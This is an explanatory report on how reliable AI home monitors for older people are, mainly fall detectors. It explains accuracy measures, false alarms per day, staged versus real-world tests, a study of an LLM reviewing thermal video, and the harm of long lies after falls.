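# AI health monitors for older people at home: reliability, false alarms and how to judge whether they help

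## What home health monitors do and how an alarm reaches help

A home health monitor is a device, or set of devices, that tracks a person at home and sends a message when something seems wrong. Most users are older people, many of whom live alone. The familiar early form is a pendant with a button, which helps only if the wearer is conscious and able to press it. Newer monitors work without a button press. Sensors on the body or in the room record movement, heat, sound or heartbeat, and software, usually a machine-learning model trained on earlier recordings, classifies the pattern as an emergency or normal activity. An alarm is any message a monitor sends to get someone to check or act. Many makers and researchers call this an "alert".

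Home health monitoring focuses mainly on falls. *TaFall* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28–35% of people aged 65 or over fall each year. Part of the harm comes from the "long lie", when someone spends an hour or more on the floor, unable to get up. A fall detector is useful for shortening that wait, since it does not prevent the fall itself.

### What each kind of monitor senses

A watch or pendant contains an accelerometer, a chip that measures acceleration many times a second, and often a gyroscope, which measures rotation. A hard fall typically shows up as a short dip in acceleration, a spike at impact and then stillness. Many watches also shine light into the skin to read the pulse. Google's Pixel Watch 3 checks whether the pulse has stopped, which *Smartwatch-based detection of loss of pulse* describes as a first for a commercial smartwatch. A chest patch records the heart's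 electrical signal for days at a time. Worn devices go wherever the person goes, but only if they remember to put them on. A relative quoted in *Patient and public involvement in the co-design and assessment of unobtrusive sensing* had seen her mother forget her fall-detection necklace.

Room sensors require nothing from the resident, but most cover only one room or part of one. Radar sends out radio waves and uses the echoes to work out position and speed, in darkness or daylight. A thermal array is a coarse grid of heat detectors that shows a person as a warm shape without a face. In *Privacy-Preserving Ambient Sensing for Activities of Daily Living*, Mohammed, Bird and colleagues (2026) tested a cheap radar and a thermal array side by side in a laboratory furnished six different ways. The two sensors distinguished movement from stillness about equally well. The thermal array scored 0.78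 and the radar 0.61 at telling apart four postures and movements, on a scale where 1 is perfect. All the data came from one volunteer, so the scores allow a comparison of the sensors but are weak evidence of how well either would work with other people.

The passive infrared motion sensor, the type found in burglar alarms, is even cheaper. It responds to changes in heat, so it cannot distinguish someone lying motionless on the floor from an empty room. Microphones can pick up a thud or a cry, but Mohammed and colleagues note that many older people reject them as eavesdropping. Door contacts record that someone went out, smart plugs record that someone boiled a kettle, and a pressure sensor under the mattress detects whether a person is lying or sitting in bed.

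People also take some readings themselves, with a blood pressure cuff, a finger clip for blood oxygen or a set of scales. This gives a few readings a day, and none on days when the person feels too ill to take them.

Research covers this range unevenly. In *Edge-AI Instrumentation Framework for Multimodal Biometric Sensing in Active Aging Environments*, Guarda, Torres-Guin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of monitoring in later life. Of these, 34 looked at movement, daily activity or falls, and only one dealt mainly with physiological signals such as heart rate or breathing.

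### One fall, from the sensor to the front door

Suppose a woman of 82 trips in her kitchen. Seven things have to go right before anyone helps her up.

A monitor can detect a problem only if its sensor is working and is either worn by the person or in the same room. Batteries run down and furniture blocks the view. *Home Health System Deployment Experience for Geriatric Care Remote Monitoring* (Lee, Weakley and colleagues, 2026) describes an 84-year-old woman with dementia who unplugged the vibration sensors in her home, despite a sticky note from the researchers asking her not to, and could not remember doing so. The team's sensors also produced about 16 gigabytes of data a day each, which clogged the local network.

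Next, software turns the signal into a score. *costream* (Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps for a sensor on the lower back. The software combines the three directions of acceleration into one magnitude, √(x² + y² + z²), which stays the same however the sensor is turned. It then cuts the stream into overlapping windows, starting a new one every second. A window without a peak above 1.4 g (1 g is the pull of gravity) scores zero, and a model gives every other window a score between 0 and 1. The 1.4 g cut-off looks safe for hard falls, since all 143 real falls in *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning* (Palmerini, Klenk and colleagues, 2020) peaked at 1.6 g or more. A slow slide down a wall may not reach the cut-off. Detectors can also mistake harmless things for falls. When Li and colleagues ran their thermal detector for 27 days in four rooms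 of two care facilities, its false alarms included someone bending to pick up an object, a backpack that hid the heat of a person's torso, and a warm patch left on a bed after its occupant had walked out of view.

The monitor then raises an alarm if the score is above a set level, called the alarm threshold. Aderinola and colleagues merge alarms less than 60 seconds apart, so that one fall produces only one alarm. On twenty-minute recordings from around real falls, their best model caught 75% of falls at a threshold of 0.5, with 0.35 false alarms an hour. At a threshold of 0.07, it caught 94%, with 3.41 false alarms an hour. Choosing between these thresholds means deciding how many false alarms are as bad as one missed fall. The team used two for illustration and left the real choice to whoever runs the service.

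Most systems now give the person a chance to cancel an alarm. Apple says that after a hard fall its watch taps the wrist, sounds an alarm and shows a message. If the wearer stays immobile for about a minute, the watch begins a 30-second countdown and then calls the emergency services. If it detects movement, it waits for the wearer to respond and makes no automatic call, so it may not call for someone who can wave an arm but cannot stand.

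In *Effect of a grace period on false alarm rates*, Hup, Bouchnaf and colleagues (2026) tested how long people need to cancel false alarms from watches that detect cardiac arrest. The 26 participants wore watches that went off at random, and they cancelled 98.3% of the vibrating alarms within 10 seconds and 99.6% within 20. However, they were awake, expecting alarms and offered a bonus for being quick, and the oldest was 64. Responding in time is harder during sleep. *From Companion to Guardian* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that asks "are you okay" and waits 60 seconds, but acknowledges that a sleeping person may not hear the question, in which case the robot would declare an emergency. A longer wait also delays help. The delay hardly matters for most falls, but for cardiac arrest Hup and colleagues cite a 6% drop in the chance of survival for each minute between the emergency call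 and the first shock.

To send an alarm outside the home, Apple's watch needs a mobile, satellite or Wi-Fi calling connection. It calls automatically only if the owner has switched on a setting called Wrist Detection. In a few regions, callers to the emergency line must first press a number, which the watch cannot do.

An alarm may go to a relative, the emergency services or a monitoring centre, where staff speak to the person and send help. People who have answered many alarms that needed no action tend to respond more slowly or less firmly to the next one, an effect known as alarm fatigue. Researchers distinguish two kinds of trust in a monitor, compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which is feeling safe when it is silent. Reliance is the more dangerous of the two if the monitor has come unplugged.

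Finally, help has to reach the person. The watch sends its latitude and longitude, which will get a crew to a block of flats but don't show which floor the person is on. Someone also needs a key to let the crew in.

Small failure rates add up along this chain. If each of the seven steps worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, help would follow about 70% of falls. A missed event is an emergency or deterioration that does not raise an alarm in time. A flat battery causes missed events just as a poor model does.

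### Emergencies, coming illness and slow change

Makers design these sensors to do more than detect falls. *A Practical Case of Monitoring Older Adults Using mmWave Radar and UWB* cites a review that lists six functions for home monitoring: following daily activities, spotting abnormal behaviour, screening for cognitive impairment, detecting falls, locating the person indoors and assessing sleep. Of these, only fall detection clearly calls for a response within minutes.

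When a monitor detects an emergency, the event is happening now, so anyone who goes to look can find out whether the alarm was right. Monitors can also warn of illness in the coming days by comparing new readings with the person's own normal pattern, or baseline. Kiplinger's *AI Apps and Tools for Older Adults at Home* gives the example of disturbed sleep and extra trips to the bathroom, which might point to a urinary infection. The right response is a phone call or a test, but it is often hard to tell whether the warning was correct, because early treatment may prevent the predicted illness. A slow change in routine, such as a walking pace that drops over half a year, calls for a care review. This kind of alert is also hard to check, because the change doesn't happen on a single day.

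One radar unit might do all three jobs. Its record on falls would still not be evidence of how reliable its infection warnings are, because falls and infections differ in how often they occur and how quickly they need a response.

Health readings also produce non-actionable alarms, which fall detection seldom does. In a non-actionable alarm, the reading is right but nobody needs to do anything. For example, a cuff may correctly report high blood pressure in someone whose doctor already knows about it and is content with it. A false alarm reports an event that did not happen.

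### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

In an invented example, a hundred older people at high risk of falling use a fall detector for 30 days, which makes 3,000 person-days. Nobody has more than one fall or more than one alarm in a day.

| | Fall that day | No fall that day |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 8 | 60 |
| **No alarm** | 2 | 2,930 |

Sensitivity is the share of real events that raise an alarm, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-events that raise no alarm, here 2,930 out of 2,990, or 98%. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are real, here 8 out of 68, or about 12%. Computer scientists call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision".

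So a detector with 98% specificity is wrong nearly nine times out of ten when it sounds, because falls are rare among the people monitored. The frequency of falls, called the base rate, is one in 300 person-days in this example. In a fitter group who fall a tenth as often, the same detector's positive predictive value would drop to about 1.3%, even if its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. There would be about as many false alarms but fewer real falls to detect.

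Counts like these should come from free-living data, which are recordings of ordinary life at home. In a laboratory session with twenty acted falls and twenty acted sit-downs, half the events are falls, far above the base rate in any home.

### Why false alarms per day is the figure to ask for

The example treated each day as one decision. Real monitors decide far more often, and specificity depends on how finely the developer slices time. The expected number of false alarms in a day is

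(1 − specificity) × number of decisions on non-events in a day.

Hup and colleagues show that a specificity percentage can be badly misleading if the reader overlooks the period it covers. One cardiac arrest detector had a specificity of 94.1% for each hour of wear, and another had 99.9% for each minute. These work out at similar numbers of false alarms, 511 and 526 per user per year, before any are cancelled. Li and colleagues make the same point about fall detection, where a seemingly good error rate of 2% per one-minute window comes to about 29 false alarms a day.

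Wearables produce windows more frequently. Palmerini and colleagues gave their models 20,783 windows of everyday movement from 180 hours of recording, or about 115 an hour. At that rate, a specificity of 95.5% means more than five false alarms an hour. Their best model produced 0.56 an hour, which is still about nine in a sixteen-hour waking day.

Even a very small false-alarm percentage can mean frequent false alarms, so the reader also needs to know how many decisions the system makes. Li and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 0.00126% for their 27-day trial. At one decision a minute, that would be one false alarm in 55 days. Their software runs 20 times a second, and if every run counted as a decision, the same rate would mean up to 22 false alarms a day before any were merged.

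The false-alarm rate from here on is therefore the number of false alarms per person per day, or per hour, of monitoring. It is only informative alongside sensitivity, because a monitor that is switched off raises no false alarms but also detects no falls. Harari, Shawen and colleagues (2021) report enough data to calculate both in *A smartphone-based online system for fall detection with alert notifications*. They gave phones with a fall detector to 23 people at high risk of falling, many of them amputees and not all of them old. Over 2,070 days the software made 14.9 million decisions and detected 27 of 37 falls. Although specificity was above 99.9%, only 37.5% of the alarms were real. A wearer would get one false alarm every 46 days on average, or about 0.02 a day. The team confirmed that 42% of these false alarms were near misses in which the wearer stumbled.

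### Programmes in use in 2026

Public bodies are already installing simple versions of these systems in large numbers. In the Luyang district of Hefei, in eastern China, a government-funded programme has put door sensors and smoke detectors in the homes of more than 600 people who live alone, most of them 80 or older. According to Xinhua's *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (2026), a community worker receives an alarm when a sensor detects no door activity for more than 24 hours. Family members, community workers and local officials respond in three tiers. The system produces around a dozen alarms a day, or about 0.02 per home, which a small team can handle.

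The door rule is cheap and unintrusive, but someone who falls just after coming home could lie there for a full day before it triggers. Xinhua does not report how many alarms were real or how many emergencies the sensors missed. Anyone writing a safety case for the programme would need both numbers. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

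A pilot in 26 Beijing households uses a palm-sized radar on the ceiling to detect falls, according to Beijing Daily's *跌倒报警器“智能守护”独居老人* (2026). When the radar detects a fall, it sends an early warning to a staffed platform. If the person is not up within 150 seconds, the system phones and texts the emergency contacts. Residents can also shout for help or pull a cord, so they can still raise an alarm if the radar misses a fall. Kuala Lumpur plans to try radar and thermal sensors in up to 50 homes from early 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Living alone, but not alone* (2026).

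## How to test fall detectors in real homes

Anyone planning a fall-detection programme needs to know how many falls the sensors will detect and how many false alarms they will raise. Most published figures come from laboratories where young volunteers fall on purpose, and they tend to be too optimistic. Tests in real homes take longer and produce messier data, but they give a much better idea of how the sensors will perform for residents.

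### Why staged falls flatter a detector

Researchers stage falls because real ones are rare. *Beyond Simulated Benchmarks* (Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that recording 100 real falls takes about 100,000 days of monitoring, or roughly 300 years for one person. Volunteers can stage falls much faster. In *Enhancing Real-World Fall Detection Using Commodity Devices* (Yasmin, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025), 16 students aged 23 to 33 fell onto an air mattress 400 times.

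In *Fall Detection in Elderly People*, Gorce and Jacquier-Bret (2025) reviewed 80 studies and found that detectors scored around 90% on average. In 25 of the studies, at least one performance measure reached 100%. The reviewers point out that the datasets consist of simulated falls, and that many teams trained a detector on one part of a dataset and tested it on the rest. Such a test uses the same room, sensor and way of falling as the training data.

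*Beyond Simulated Benchmarks* measures how much of that performance survives contact with real falls. The team trained six detectors on staged falls by 14 people. They then tested each detector twice, on staged falls that it had not seen and on real falls from a set of 150. They scored the results with F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV) in one number between 0 and 1:

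F1 = 2 × sensitivity × PPV ÷ (sensitivity + PPV)

Five of the six detectors scored between 0.94 and 0.98 on staged falls, but between 0.37 and 0.62 on real ones. Missed falls account for most of the drop. The detector with the highest staged score caught 99% of staged falls but only 37% of real ones.

The sixth detector helps explain the drop, because people can read its rules. It turns each three-second stretch of movement into a few symbols, one of which records how hard the impact was. When the team trained it on staged falls, all 20 of its strongest fall patterns included a hard impact, above 2.5 g. When they trained it on real falls, the strongest patterns also included medium impacts, of 1.8 to 2.5 g. A detector trained only on hard landings will therefore tend to miss softer falls, such as when someone slides down a wardrobe.

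Training data seem to matter more here than the choice of method. When trained on real falls, the best four detectors reached F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.83. They achieved most of that performance with only 30 to 60 real falls.

Staged sessions also leave out most of ordinary life. Yasmin and colleagues recorded eight everyday activities, such as sweeping the floor and putting on a jacket. When ten students took the detector home, it gave false alarms when they went downstairs or lifted heavy objects. Four older people then used it for three hours a day and averaged 15 to 21 false alarms each a day. After the team retrained the detector on alarms that the students had marked as right or wrong, four other older people averaged two to four a day, or about one for every hour of use.

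Carefully staged falls can be good enough for training a detector, provided that the test uses real falls. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* describes a detector trained on laboratory falls designed to copy the most common ways older people fall. It detected 8 of 10 real falls, with 0.05 to 0.15 false alarms an hour.

### Recordings of real falls

In *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* (2012), Bagalà, Becker and colleagues ran 13 published algorithms on recordings of 29 real falls. Most had done well in the laboratory, but on average they caught 57% of the real falls. They raised between 3 and 85 false alarms a day, depending on the algorithm. The best performer caught 83% of the falls with 0.21 false alarms an hour, according to *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system*, but that false-alarm rate is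 based on only about 24 hours of older people's everyday movement.

Progress since then has been slow because data are scarce. *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology* (Broadley, Klenk and colleagues, 2018) found only 22 articles that met its criteria for a real-world evaluation. The main shared resource is FARSEEING, a repository of clinically verified falls that wearable sensors recorded during everyday life. It holds 208 falls from 92 people, whose average age was 76. Each recording lasts 20 minutes, with the fall near the middle. Most recent work, including the study by Palmerini and colleagues, uses the falls recorded by sensors worn on the lower back.

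### Scoring a continuous recording

A test can be too easy even when the falls are real. The usual method takes a few seconds around each known fall and other stretches without a fall, then checks whether the detector can tell them apart. In a home, nobody knows in advance when a fall will happen. The five-step costream protocol, which Aderinola and colleagues published in 2025 and revised in 2026, runs the detector over the whole recording instead.

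1. Score overlapping windows from 0 to 1, starting a new one every second. The team tried windows of 3, 10, 30 and 60 seconds.
2. Build a confidence map. Because the windows overlap, each instant has several scores, and the map keeps the highest: P(t) = the maximum score of all windows that contain time t.
3. Apply the alarm threshold, τ. Each unbroken stretch in which P(t) is above τ is one episode.
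4. Merge episodes less than 60 seconds apart into one alarm, timed by its highest-scoring window.
5. Compare the alarms with the known fall. An alarm counts as a hit if it overlaps the period from one second before the impact to 20 seconds after it. Any other alarm is false, and a fall with no overlapping alarm is a missed event.

Suppose a man hits the floor exactly ten minutes into a recording. The detector uses 10-second windows and a threshold of 0.5. The window that starts at 9:59 scores 0.9 and the next, which starts at 10:00, scores 0.6, so the map stays above the threshold from 9:59 to 10:10. This single episode counts as a hit because it overlaps the fall. Six minutes earlier, the man had dropped heavily into a chair, and six windows in a row had scored above 0.5. Scoring each window separately would count six errors, but costream counts one false alarm, which is also what a monitoring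 centre would experience.

Whether a test counts every false alarm or groups them into episodes can change which detector looks best. One study had 145 real falls from 41 people and set aside nine of those people, with 21 falls, for a final check. On the rest, it compared five detection methods in 20 comparisons, combining four window lengths with five ways of dividing the people between training and testing. The same method came out best overall under both ways of counting, but the best method differed in 6 of the 20 comparisons. The biggest differences came from detectors that fire in bursts. One neural network fired about six times per false-alarm episode, while the overall winner fired 1.1 times.

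The final check is the best guide to how well these detectors would work for new people. The team fixed the threshold beforehand, using a cost ratio of two. The detector that performed best overall caught 19 of the 21 falls and raised four false alarms in seven hours of recording, or about nine per sixteen-hour day at that rate.

Every 20 minutes of those recordings contains a fall, however, which is why 19 of the 23 alarms were real. If false alarms came just as often on ordinary days, and the wearer fell once in 1,000 days, there would be about 9,000 false alarms for every fall. Aderinola and colleagues caution that their false-alarm rates may not apply to everyday life. They also found that counting alarms from further ahead of the impact as hits raised 12 of 100 F1 scores, by up to 0.065, and lowered none. Testers should therefore define a hit before they see any results.

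### Weeks and months of ordinary life

Longer tests give a more reliable estimate of the false-alarm rate and show what happens when people grow tired of a device. In *Sensitivity and false alarm rate of a fall sensor* (2015), 16 older people used an accelerometer system for 15,500 hours in total. It detected 12 of their 15 falls and raised 0.049 false alarms an hour, or 1.2 per 24 hours of use. That is about 760 false alarms over the whole study, so roughly one alarm in 64 was real. A small change to the data analysis cut the rate to 0.025 an hour, but the higher figure deserves more weight because it describes the system as it ran. If researchers adjust a detector after seeing its mistakes, they need new recordings to show that the improvement is real.

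*In-Home Evaluation of the Neo Care Artificial Intelligence Sound-Based Fall Detection System* (Maher, Dankiw and colleagues, 2024) tested a plug-in device that listens for thuds, cries and breaking glass. It ran for 12 weeks in 18 Australian households, each with someone over 65 who had fallen in the past year. The device activated 4,939 times, nine of them for falls. The others came from everyday sounds, including dogs, the television and someone chopping vegetables. That is more than three false activations per household per day, though the device checks with the resident before it contacts anyone.

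In the study, Neo detected 9 of 12 falls, a sensitivity of 75%. But the participants' logbooks listed 28 falls or other events of concern. The researchers left out six that happened outdoors and ten that happened while the device was disconnected, either because the Wi-Fi had failed or because the resident had switched it off, for example out of irritation with its false alarms. If the ten count as misses, Neo detected 9 of 22 events, or 41%.

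Both percentages are correct. The software detected 75% of the indoor falls that happened while it was running, but only 41% of all indoor falls in these households. Even a detected fall did not always bring help, as Neo alerted a caregiver after only four of the nine.

Maher and colleagues also report a specificity of 6.8%, but this figure depends heavily on what they counted. They included only the 5,291 harmless sounds that Neo had picked out, 361 of which did not trigger an alarm. If they had counted every uneventful minute as a true negative, the same device would have scored above 99%.

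The logbooks are a weak point in studies like this one, because researchers cannot count a fall the detector missed if nobody wrote it down. The researchers phoned each household weekly to collect the entries. They excluded people with diagnosed dementia, who would find it hardest to keep a log and may be among those most in need of a monitor.

The 27-day trial of the thermal detector TaFall took place in four care-facility rooms, which Li and colleagues describe as homes. They report no real falls there, so the trial measured false alarms but not sensitivity. Their headline detection rate of 98.26% comes from staged falls by volunteers aged 20 to 39. In a separate bathroom test, with the same high threshold as in the care facilities, the detector caught all 25 staged falls in a shower.

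It is reasonable to measure fall detection and false alarms separately, since any home can supply data on false alarms even when nobody falls. The results still don't show how many falls by older residents TaFall would catch. Maher and colleagues cite a wearable detector that detected 94% of falls in the laboratory but 25% in real use.

### A language model that watches thermal video

In October 2026, Junca and Junca tested a new kind of detector in *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*. A thermal camera and a microphone run all the time, and a simple filter picks out moments with sudden noise or movement. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 3.8 Flash then reviews a short clip of each moment and reports whether someone fell. It had no specific training in recognising falls in thermal images and follows a few lines of written instructions, called a prompt.

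The laboratory test used a public set of thermal recordings in which six adults aged 27 to 37 staged falls. The model recognised 67% of 414 falls and raised no false alarms on 499 clips of people walking, sitting or lying on the floor and getting up. These figures exclude 24 falls from a bed, all of which the model missed.

The home test used one room over eight days. The filter sent the model 395 clips during 76 hours of ordinary life, and the model did not label any of them a fall. The model caught four of the nine staged falls that were visible to the camera. It missed all 15 clips of falls that ended out of sight, behind the bed or below the edge of the picture.

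Many of these misses came from one cautious instruction in the prompt not to count it as a fall when a person goes out of view, for instance behind furniture. The model applied this rule even to people lying along the edge of the picture. It missed 20 falls at home, though in 16 of them its explanation described the person losing balance or collapsing.

When Junca and Junca removed the sentence from the prompt, sensitivity rose from 69% to 83% on the two laboratory performers held out for testing. At home, the model now caught all nine visible falls and 13 of the 15 hidden ones. It raised no false alarms on the 73 ordinary clips they rechecked, but it labelled two deliberate lie-downs as falls. Prompt wording therefore works like an alarm threshold and needs testing wherever the camera is installed.

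Detection rates also depend on the model version. With the same prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash caught 86% of those two performers' falls, 3.7 caught 80% and 3.8 caught 69%. An automatic update could make a monitor miss more falls without anyone in the home noticing.

For comparison, Junca and Junca built two conventional detectors from the laboratory recordings. One combines many small decision rules, and the other detects a sudden drop in the height of the warm shape.

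| | Laboratory falls caught | Laboratory non-falls labelled as falls | Visible home falls caught | False alarms per day at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash, original prompt** | 69% | 0% | 4 of 9 | 0 |
| **Combined decision rules** | 100% | 1.1% | 6 of 9 | 14.2 |
| **Sudden-drop rule** | 94% | 1.1% | 7 of 9 | 23.9 |

On laboratory results alone, a buyer would choose the combined rules, and would then get a false alarm roughly every 100 minutes.

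The comparison is not quite even, though, because the conventional detectors came straight from the laboratory, while the prompt's cautious sentence was written in response to earlier recordings from the same camera. Both authors founded Senecta, which is developing the monitor and paid for the study. They and their team staged the home falls in a room they use.

They also excluded one afternoon when the model reported a fall, explaining that they had been testing the system at the time. Including that afternoon would give one false alarm in 80 hours. A warm body was in view in only 10% of the frames recorded over the eight days, so most of the footage showed an empty room.

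### How little a handful of falls can prove

Twelve falls out of 15 is 80%, but the true sensitivity could be well above or below that. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true values that fit the result reasonably well. To find the lower end, suppose that the true sensitivity is p, and work out the chance of catching 12 or more falls out of 15:

P(12 or more) = Σ C(15, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁵⁻ᵏ, for k = 12 to 15

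Here C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k falls from 15. When p is 52%, the chance of detecting 12 or more falls is 2.5%, so lower values of p fit the result poorly. The same calculation for 12 or fewer gives an upper end of 96%. The sensor might therefore miss anywhere from one in 25 falls to almost half of them.

The table applies this method to the tests described so far, including the study in which Harari and colleagues gave phones to people at high risk of falling.

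| Test | Falls | Caught | Sensitivity | 95% interval | False alarms per 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sensitivity and false alarm rate of a fall sensor* | Real | 12 of 15 | 80% | 52–96% | 1.2 |
| Maher and colleagues | Real | 9 of 12 | 75% | 43–95% | More than 3 per household |
| *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* | Real | 8 of 10 | 80% | 44–97% | 1.2–3.6 |
| Harari and colleagues | Real | 27 of 37 | 73% | 56–86% | 0.02 |
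| Aderinola and colleagues, final check | Real | 19 of 21 | 90% | 70–99% | 14 |
| Junca and Junca, original prompt, at home | Staged | 4 of 9 | 44% | 14–79% | 0 in 76 hours |

The intervals overlap too much to rank these detectors by sensitivity. They are also somewhat too narrow, because the method treats every fall as independent, and falls by the same person tend to be alike. The false-alarm rates differ far more, by a factor of several hundred, and the longer studies measured them over thousands of hours. When choosing between two detectors, the false-alarm rate is often more informative than a few points of sensitivity.

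A count of zero false alarms needs the same caution. If false alarms arrive at random at a rate of λ an hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), and it falls to 5% when λ is about 3 ÷ T (the "rule of three"). For 76 hours without a false alarm, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.04 an hour, or about one a day. Junca and Junca use a slightly stricter calculation and give an upper limit of 1.2 a day. By the rule of three, a maker would need about three months of monitoring without a false alarm to claim less than one a month.

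A home test needs about 60 falls to measure a sensitivity of around 80% to within ten percentage points either way. If people fall once every 1,000 days on average, that means monitoring about 165 people for a year. The people in the study by Harari and colleagues fell about once every 56 days. At that rate, about 37 people could supply 60 falls in three months. It therefore makes sense to measure sensitivity in people who fall often, and false alarms in the wider group that will use the monitor.

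### What Apple and other large makers have disclosed

Apple has collected far more data than any study above. By the time it introduced fall detection in 2018, it had more than 250,000 days of recordings from over 2,500 people, according to Popular Science's *The Apple Watch learned to detect falls*. The participants included patients at a movement disorder clinic, residents of assisted living facilities, and friends and family of Apple employees. The recordings included real falls, such as a tumble from a ladder or a trip while getting dressed. At one fall per 1,000 days, they would contain about 250 falls, more than all of FARSEEING.

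With that many falls, Apple could have reported sensitivity to within about five percentage points, but the 2018 account gives neither a sensitivity nor a false-alarm rate. Chapter's consumer guide, *apple watch fall detection guide*, quotes Apple's support pages as saying that the watch "cannot detect all falls" and that active people are more likely to set it off. This advice is useful, but a care commissioner cannot use it to work out how many falls the watch will miss or how many calls it will generate.

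The chapter also mentions a 2021 test in which the Apple Watch recognised only 14 of 300 simulated falls. This is weak evidence about real falls, because staged ones can make a detector look worse than it is as well as better. Apple developed the detector from real falls, so it may be right to ignore someone dropping onto a mat.

Other large makers give buyers little more evidence. Chapter notes that very few long-term, real-world tests of any fall-detecting watch or wearable are on record. A commissioner buying hundreds of devices can ask the maker for results from everyday use and make the contract depend on seeing them.

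### A checklist for a claimed accuracy figure

- Who fell, and did they mean to? A result from staged falls shows that the sensor can work, but it is not an estimate of sensitivity in older people.
- Did the same people, rooms or recordings appear in both training and testing? If so, expect worse results in a new home.
- Did the detector run on continuous recordings? Clips cut around known falls make the task easier.
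- How many false alarms were there per person per day? If the maker gives only a percentage, ask how many decisions the detector makes in a day, and for how much of the test anyone was in range.
- Do the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate come from the same threshold, the same software version and, for a language model, the same prompt?
- How many falls did the test include? With 15 caught out of 20, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%.
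- Which falls did the researchers leave out? Add back any that happened while the device was off, unworn or disconnected, and work out the percentage again.
- What counted as a detection? It could be a high score inside the software, an alarm on the device or a call that reached someone who could help.
- How did the researchers learn about falls that the detector missed? A diary alone will probably undercount them.
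- Who paid for the test, and did anyone adjust the detector or exclude data after seeing the results?

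## How many false alarms to accept for each emergency caught

A detector with a lower alarm threshold catches more falls but also raises more false alarms. The best setting depends on how often the person falls, how much harm a missed fall does and how much trouble a false alarm causes. If the threshold is fixed, the maker has already chosen the setting for the buyer.

### What share of alarms will be real

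Three figures are enough to predict the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are real. Let s be the sensitivity, r the number of falls per person per day and f the number of false alarms per person per day. The monitor then raises s × r true alarms a day and f false ones, so

PPV = (s × r) ÷ (s × r + f)

In the 15,500-hour study *Sensitivity and false alarm rate of a fall sensor*, the sensor raised 12 true alarms and about 760 false ones, so only 1.6% of its alarms were real. A later change to the analysis roughly halved the false alarms. If the revised analysis still caught the same 12 falls, 3% of its alarms would have been real.

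These participants fell often, about once every 43 days of use. If someone who falls once a year wore the same sensor around the clock, it would raise about 430 false alarms a year and have an 80% chance of catching the fall, so about one alarm in 540 would be real.

Small gains in specificity can matter a lot when falls are this rare. Scheurer, Koch and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Technical Validation of the AIDE-MOI Fall Detection Algorithm*, tested two versions of a sensor stuck to the chest, back or abdomen. The 20 participants had an average age of 86, and all but one lived in care institutions. Specificity per minute rose only from 99.996% to 99.998% between versions, but the share of alarms that were real falls (PPV) rose from 9% to 57%, partly because the new version also caught more falls.

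Dividing false alarms by falls caught shows how many false alarms someone must deal with for each real one. The last column applies each sensor's results to a person who wears it day and night and falls once a year.

| Monitor | Falls caught | False alarms | False alarms per fall caught | The same, at one fall a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sensitivity and false alarm rate of a fall sensor*, real-time version | 12 of 15 | About 760 | 63 | About 540 |
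| Scheurer and colleagues, first version | 3 of 11 | 29 | 10 | About 83 |
| Scheurer and colleagues, second version | 16 of 20 | 12 | 0.75 | About 11 |

The ratio can be even worse when older people use a detector on their own. In *Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Fall Detection Device* (2016), 18 older adults used a device with GPS and automatic detection for up to four months. The devices gave 84 false alarms and one alarm for a real fall. Ten participants left the study early.

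### What happens after a fall that nobody notices

Whether 11 false alarms per fall is acceptable depends on how harmful a missed fall is. Each year, 30% of people over 65 and 50% of those over 80 fall at least once, according to *Understanding The Scale, Impact, And Care Trajectory For Patients* (2026), the protocol for a large English study of long lies (long periods spent on the floor after a fall).

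*Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor* (Fleming and Brayne, 2008) gives the most detailed account of what happens after a fall. Fleming and Brayne followed 110 people aged over 90, mostly in Cambridge, for a year, using weekly reports, phone calls and visits. Sixty per cent of them fell, 265 times in all. The person was alone in 82% of the falls and needed help to get up after 66% of them.

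Of the 265 falls, 40 (15%) left the person on the floor for an hour or more, including 26 that left them there for more than two hours. The time on the floor was unknown for another 16. So even at this age, most falls do not end in a long lie, because the person gets up or someone comes. Long lies were more common, at 28%, when the person was alone and could not get up.

Call alarms did little to prevent the long lies. The person had an alarm in 38 of them but did not use it to get help in 37 of those cases. People with severe cognitive impairment had about eight times the odds of a long lie, though the study was small and the 95% interval runs from 2 to 31. These people probably have the most to gain from a detector that needs no button press.

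The falls a detector misses may also be milder than average. The second version of the sensor that Scheurer and colleagues tested caught every fall that had consequences for the person, which they attribute to the harder impact of those falls. But someone who slides gently to the floor can be just as unable to get up.

### How much of the harm comes from the wait

People who lie on the floor for a long time after a fall do worse afterwards, but a monitor can prevent only the harm caused by the wait for help. In the Cambridge study, 8 of the 20 people who had such a long lie suffered a serious injury, and 12 had a fall-related hospital admission during the year. After adjustment for age, sex and mobility, their odds of each outcome were about four times those of other people who fell. They also moved into long-term care at 3.4 times the rate of the others, but this fell to 2.3 times after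 adjustment, and the confidence interval of 0.8 to 7.0 is compatible with no difference.

Delay is only one possible explanation. A broken hip can itself cause a long lie by keeping someone on the floor. Dementia makes it harder to call for help and is also a common reason for moving into care. Fleming and Brayne did not adjust these outcomes for cognitive impairment, although it was the strongest predictor of a long lie.

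Later studies have the same difficulty. In *Re-contact rates with a UK ambulance service following paramedic referral*, 18 of 23 patients who had lain on the floor for an hour or more called the ambulance service again within six months, compared with 20 of 33 who had lain there for less time. With so few patients, that difference could easily be due to chance. Dementia may matter more, since 14 of the 15 patients diagnosed with it called again.

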